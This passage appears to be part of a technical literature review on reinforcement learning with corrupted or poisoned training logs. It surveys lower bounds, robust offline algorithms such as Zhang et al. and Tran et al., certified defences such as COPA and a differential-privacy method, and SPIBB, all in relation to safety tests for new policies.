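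The result doesn't give the lower bound that a safety test needs. It bounds an average squared error, with unspecified constants, and it covers false rewards but not false states or actions. More fundamentally, the algorithm has to run the policy it is evaluating, which a safety test is meant to avoid. Robust-TD would be more useful for monitoring a policy after deployment. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), a follow-up, uses similar safeguards to learn a good policy online from partly corrupted rewards, so it has the same limitation.

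### Learning a policy from a corrupted log

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider a fixed log in which an adversary can replace a share $\varepsilon$ of the transitions. They assume a linear problem, where $d$ features of each state and action determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state. They prove that, for any algorithm, there are cases where the policy it finds falls short of the best one by at least an amount of order $dH\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the number of steps.

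A simple table with one feature for each pair of state and action illustrates the proof. With $d$ pairs, at least one makes up no more than $1/d$ of the log. An adversary who uses the whole budget on that pair can change its average reward by about $d\varepsilon$. Suppose another action has a reward halfway between the pair's true and falsified averages. The learner then can't tell from the log which of the two actions is better, and either choice could be wrong. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the adversary can replace every record of the rarest pair. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) proves a related limit using a tree of states, where the adversary erases all the rewards at one rarely visited leaf.

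Zhang and colleagues' algorithm works backward from the last step, as fitted Q-evaluation can, but replaces ordinary regression with a version that tolerates outliers. If the log covers every direction in the feature space, the loss comes close to the theoretical limit, apart from extra factors of $H$, and the algorithm doesn't require knowing $\varepsilon$. If coverage is incomplete, the algorithm also lowers the value of poorly covered actions by a penalty that depends on $\varepsilon$.

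They show with a two-action example that knowing the corrupted share is necessary. Suppose the first action has a share $\varepsilon$ of the records and succeeds in all of them, while the second action has the rest and succeeds in half. If the data are clean, the first action is best. But the data could look the same if the first action always fails and an adversary changed all its records. An algorithm that learns the best policy from clean data has to choose the first action in both cases, so it loses 0.5 when the data are corrupted. Adaptive confidence intervals have a similar difficulty when the corrupted share is unknown.

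These results concern the gap between a learned policy and the best one, so they don't give a lower confidence bound on a particular policy's performance. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the factor $d$ is also unavoidable in off-policy evaluation. The simple attack on the rarest pair doesn't settle the question, because that pair may matter little to the policy being tested. In the variant where only the last action matters, replacing 1% of the trajectories changes the estimate by at most 0.016, and dividing the states into more categories wouldn't raise that limit as long as the weights stayed below 1.6.

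Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, reduce the dependence on $d$ by assuming that only $s$ of the features matter, without knowing which. They allow more features than trajectories and let an adversary corrupt a share $\varepsilon$ of whole trajectories. If the log covers at least the best policy, their bound on the loss is of order

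$$H^3\sqrt{s\kappa\varepsilon}$$

once the log is large enough, where $\kappa$ measures how well the log covers that policy. The comparable earlier bound has $d$ in place of $s$. If ten features out of 10,000 matter, the new bound is about 32 times smaller. However, the regression that achieves it is too expensive to compute in general, and the practical alternative has a weaker guarantee. Tran and colleagues also found that penalizing individual actions, as Zhang and colleagues do, can make the guarantee meaningless when the relevant features are unknown. They penalize the estimated value of a whole policy instead. Their guarantee, too, compares a learned policy with the best one and can't be used as the lower bound in a safety test.

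### Certifying the training process

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) protects the learning step, which chooses the candidate. It assigns each training trajectory to one of $u$ groups according to its content, trains a separate policy on each group, and lets the policies vote on the action in each state. Adding or removing $K$ trajectories can affect at most $K$ policies, so if the winning action leads by more than $2K$ votes, these changes can't alter the result. With 50 policies and a vote of 35 to 15, adding or removing up to nine trajectories can't change the chosen action. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, since it removes one and adds another.

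Two variants of the method also count votes from recent states. They helped in the video game Freeway, where good actions tend to stay the same from one moment to the next, but often didn't help in Breakout or a highway driving simulation.

COPA can also compute a lower bound on the total reward. It finds every action that $K$ changes could cause in each state, follows all the resulting trajectories, and reports the lowest total. The bound holds with certainty, without a $\delta$, but only if the environment is deterministic and every episode starts in the same state. Following the trajectories also requires a simulator or the real environment. A hospital therefore can't calculate the bound from its log, and the bound wouldn't hold for insulin treatment because patients don't respond deterministically.

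*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* removes the requirement of a deterministic environment. It adds random noise during training, using techniques from differential privacy, so that no small group of records can have much effect on the learned policy. If $\pi$ comes from the clean data and $\tilde\pi$ from the corrupted data, then

$$J(\tilde\pi)\ge e^{-\eta}\big(J(\pi)-b\delta'\big),$$

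where $b$ is the largest possible total reward, and $\eta$ and $\delta'$ depend on the noise and the number of changes allowed. In the experiments, the guaranteed loss stayed within 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. But the formula starts from $J(\pi)$, the performance of the cleanly trained policy when it runs. Off-policy evaluation would have to estimate that first, so the formula doesn't replace the safety test's lower bound.

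Either method could still be combined with a safety test. Certified training would limit how far corrupted records can affect the candidate, and the test would accept or reject the candidate using a lower bound that allows for corruption. The bound would be valid for any candidate chosen without the test set, so combining the two would weaken neither guarantee.

### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

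*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, a method that avoids a separate safety test. SPIBB counts how often the log contains each action in each state. Where the count is below a chosen number $N_\wedge$, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action. Among the other actions, it chooses whichever looks best in a model of the environment estimated from the log. SPIBB therefore requires knowing the old policy itself.

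On clean data with finitely many states, the new policy is worse than the old one by at most

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|2^{|\mathcal X|}}{\delta}}-\big(\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_b)\big)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\hat J$ is performance in the estimated model. Everything in the formula is computable, so in principle an analyst could accept the policy only if $\zeta$ is zero or negative, which would make the formula a usable safety test on clean data.

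In practice the first term is very large. For a grid with 25 squares, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and $\delta=0.05$, reducing it to 0.1 takes an $N_\wedge$ of about 33 million. Laroche and colleagues treat $N_\wedge$ as a setting to tune. They repeated their experiments 100,000 times on each problem, and SPIBB outperformed the competing methods, including the importance-sampling method of Thomas and colleagues, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. These results are evidence that SPIBB performs well, but they don't prove that a policy learned with a small $N_\wedge$ is safe.

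No published study seems to have tested SPIBB on corrupted data. The count rule should offer some protection, because a few forged successes can't make the policy take a rare action more often than before. But SPIBB still uses the rewards recorded for rare actions when it estimates the value of earlier states, so a forged success can lead the policy to a state it would otherwise avoid. Once forged records bring the count up to $N_\wedge$, the algorithm treats them as fully reliable, and the formula for $\zeta$ doesn't account for possible corruption.

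Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes extend the method in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) to cases where the old policy's probabilities are unknown, such as treatments chosen by doctors. They estimate the probabilities from the log and prove a guarantee relative to the true old policy, with little loss of performance in their experiments. If the log is corrupted, though, false records could also change the estimate of the old policy, which SPIBB copies when data are scarce.
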